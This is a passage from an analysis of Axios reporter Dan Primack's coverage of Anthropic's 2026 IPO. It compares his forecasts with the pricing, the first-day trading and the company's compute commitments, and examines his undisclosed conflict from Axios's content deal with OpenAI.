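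Primack's strongest point, which he made in his own voice, was that Anthropic still needed the money. He conceded that Anthropic could delay and raise more from private investors, but wrote that no frontier lab could sit out the capital markets. The concession matters because OpenAI was in the same position and chose to delay. The need for capital explains why Anthropic had to raise a lot of it soon, but doesn't quite explain why it had to do so on the Nasdaq.

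Primack thought that only "a major unwinding of the AI trade" might change Anthropic's plans. Shares had opened lower that morning, though not drastically, and he said it was hard to separate worries about AI from those about oil prices and interest rates.

Primack's list of things that could stop the offering left out regulation and product liability, which he mentioned at the start as new questions others had raised but never returned to. He also didn't consider whether Amodei might be sincere enough about the danger to postpone the IPO.

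### From the filing to the first day of trading

Primack was already covering Anthropic's IPO preparations in August, when Axios published his article "Anthropic ramps up pre-IPO dealmaking". On Monday 26 October he reported that Anthropic had filed publicly. In *Anthropic files for its IPO*, Primack (2026) wrote that the shares could begin trading before Thanksgiving on 26 November, and they began trading a week before the holiday.

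The filing gave no target for the offering. Primack reported "speculation" that Anthropic could seek around $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and he was right to call it that. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. Demand was strong enough for it to sell more shares at a higher price. Oreskovic (2026) reported the final price of $83 and a valuation of $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, published by Fortune on 18 November.

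The offering raised $81.3 billion, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, Thursday 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The rumoured sum was about a fifth too high, and the rumoured valuation about a third too high. The implied share of the company for sale was close, since raising $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation means selling 5%, and Anthropic sold about 5.4%.

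Anthropic's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99 before falling. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed at just over $97, up 17% on the offer price. Anyone who bought at the opening price and kept the shares was down about 13% by the close.

News outlets called Anthropic's IPO the largest in history because its $81.3 billion exceeded the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. In his October article, Primack put SpaceX's total at nearly $86 billion because he included the greenshoe, an option that lets the banks running an offering sell extra shares if there is demand for them. Anthropic holds the record when the greenshoe is excluded. Its total covers only the 980 million shares sold at $83 in the basic offering, so comparing it with Primack's figure would wrongly make SpaceX's IPO look larger.

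Anthropic went public in 2026, as he had forecast in September, about nine weeks after the article. It is less clear whether his reasons were right. Investors still wanted to buy after the safety uproar, as he had said they would, and the shares priced above the original range, with no sign of a discount for the company's public benefit status.

The filings further support the argument about money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it in the next 12 months. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares, so the company received around $79 billion before fees. The proceeds from the largest IPO ever would cover those commitments for a little over a year, not counting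 Anthropic's revenue and existing cash.

The same figures count against the cynical argument. If Anthropic has already signed contracts for the computing, building models more slowly won't save it much money, at least in the near term. The figures also modestly support the argument from transparency. The IPO allowed the public to learn that a company calling for restraint had taken on obligations it can probably meet only by selling much more AI.

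Market conditions were worse than Primack could have expected in September. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just lost its chief executive in a scandal, and some investors feared a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress. Anthropic went ahead with its debut even though US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. Primack had made an exception in his forecast for a "major unwinding", but he never said how large a fall would qualify, so the exception was difficult to prove wrong.

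### Axios's deal with OpenAI

Primack's employer, Axios, has a business relationship with OpenAI, which he covers. In January 2025, Axios announced a three-year deal under which OpenAI would pay for new local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville (Axios, 2025). ChatGPT would draw on Axios journalism to answer users' questions, with attribution and links, and Axios could build products with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced the deal the same day, describing it as a content partnership.

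*Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), a feature in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that Axios and OpenAI had since raised the number of newsletters to thirteen. It also reported that OpenAI could train its models on Axios's free published coverage, which Axios's own article on the deal had not mentioned. That coverage presumably includes Primack's work, since Pro Rata is free. Neither company would say how much OpenAI was paying or whether the deal prevented Axios from suing it.

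In late 2023, VandeHei, who runs Axios, had started talking to Altman and others at AI companies about the future of the media. When CJR asked him about conflicts of interest, he said the agreement was "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write," he said, and he left it to readers to judge whether the coverage was biased. CJR noted that Axios had continued to report damaging allegations against OpenAI, including that ChatGPT had played a role in teenage suicides.

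Readers can only make that judgement if they know about the deal, and Axios often doesn't tell them. CJR found that Axios disclosed the arrangement in stories about media deals but not in most of its other coverage of OpenAI. An unnamed employee told the magazine that the lack of transparency had contributed to unease among reporters. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which is about money for newsrooms, ends with a disclosure. Primack's two articles on the Anthropic IPO also discuss OpenAI's plans, but neither includes a disclosure.

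Primack's coverage is hard to read as a favour to OpenAI. In September he made the case for its chief rival's offering, two days after Altman had called the timing ill-advised, and OpenAI's deal with Axios pays for local newsletters rather than his. But he disclosed NBC's investment in Axios when Pro Rata launched, and he could have disclosed the OpenAI deal just as easily.
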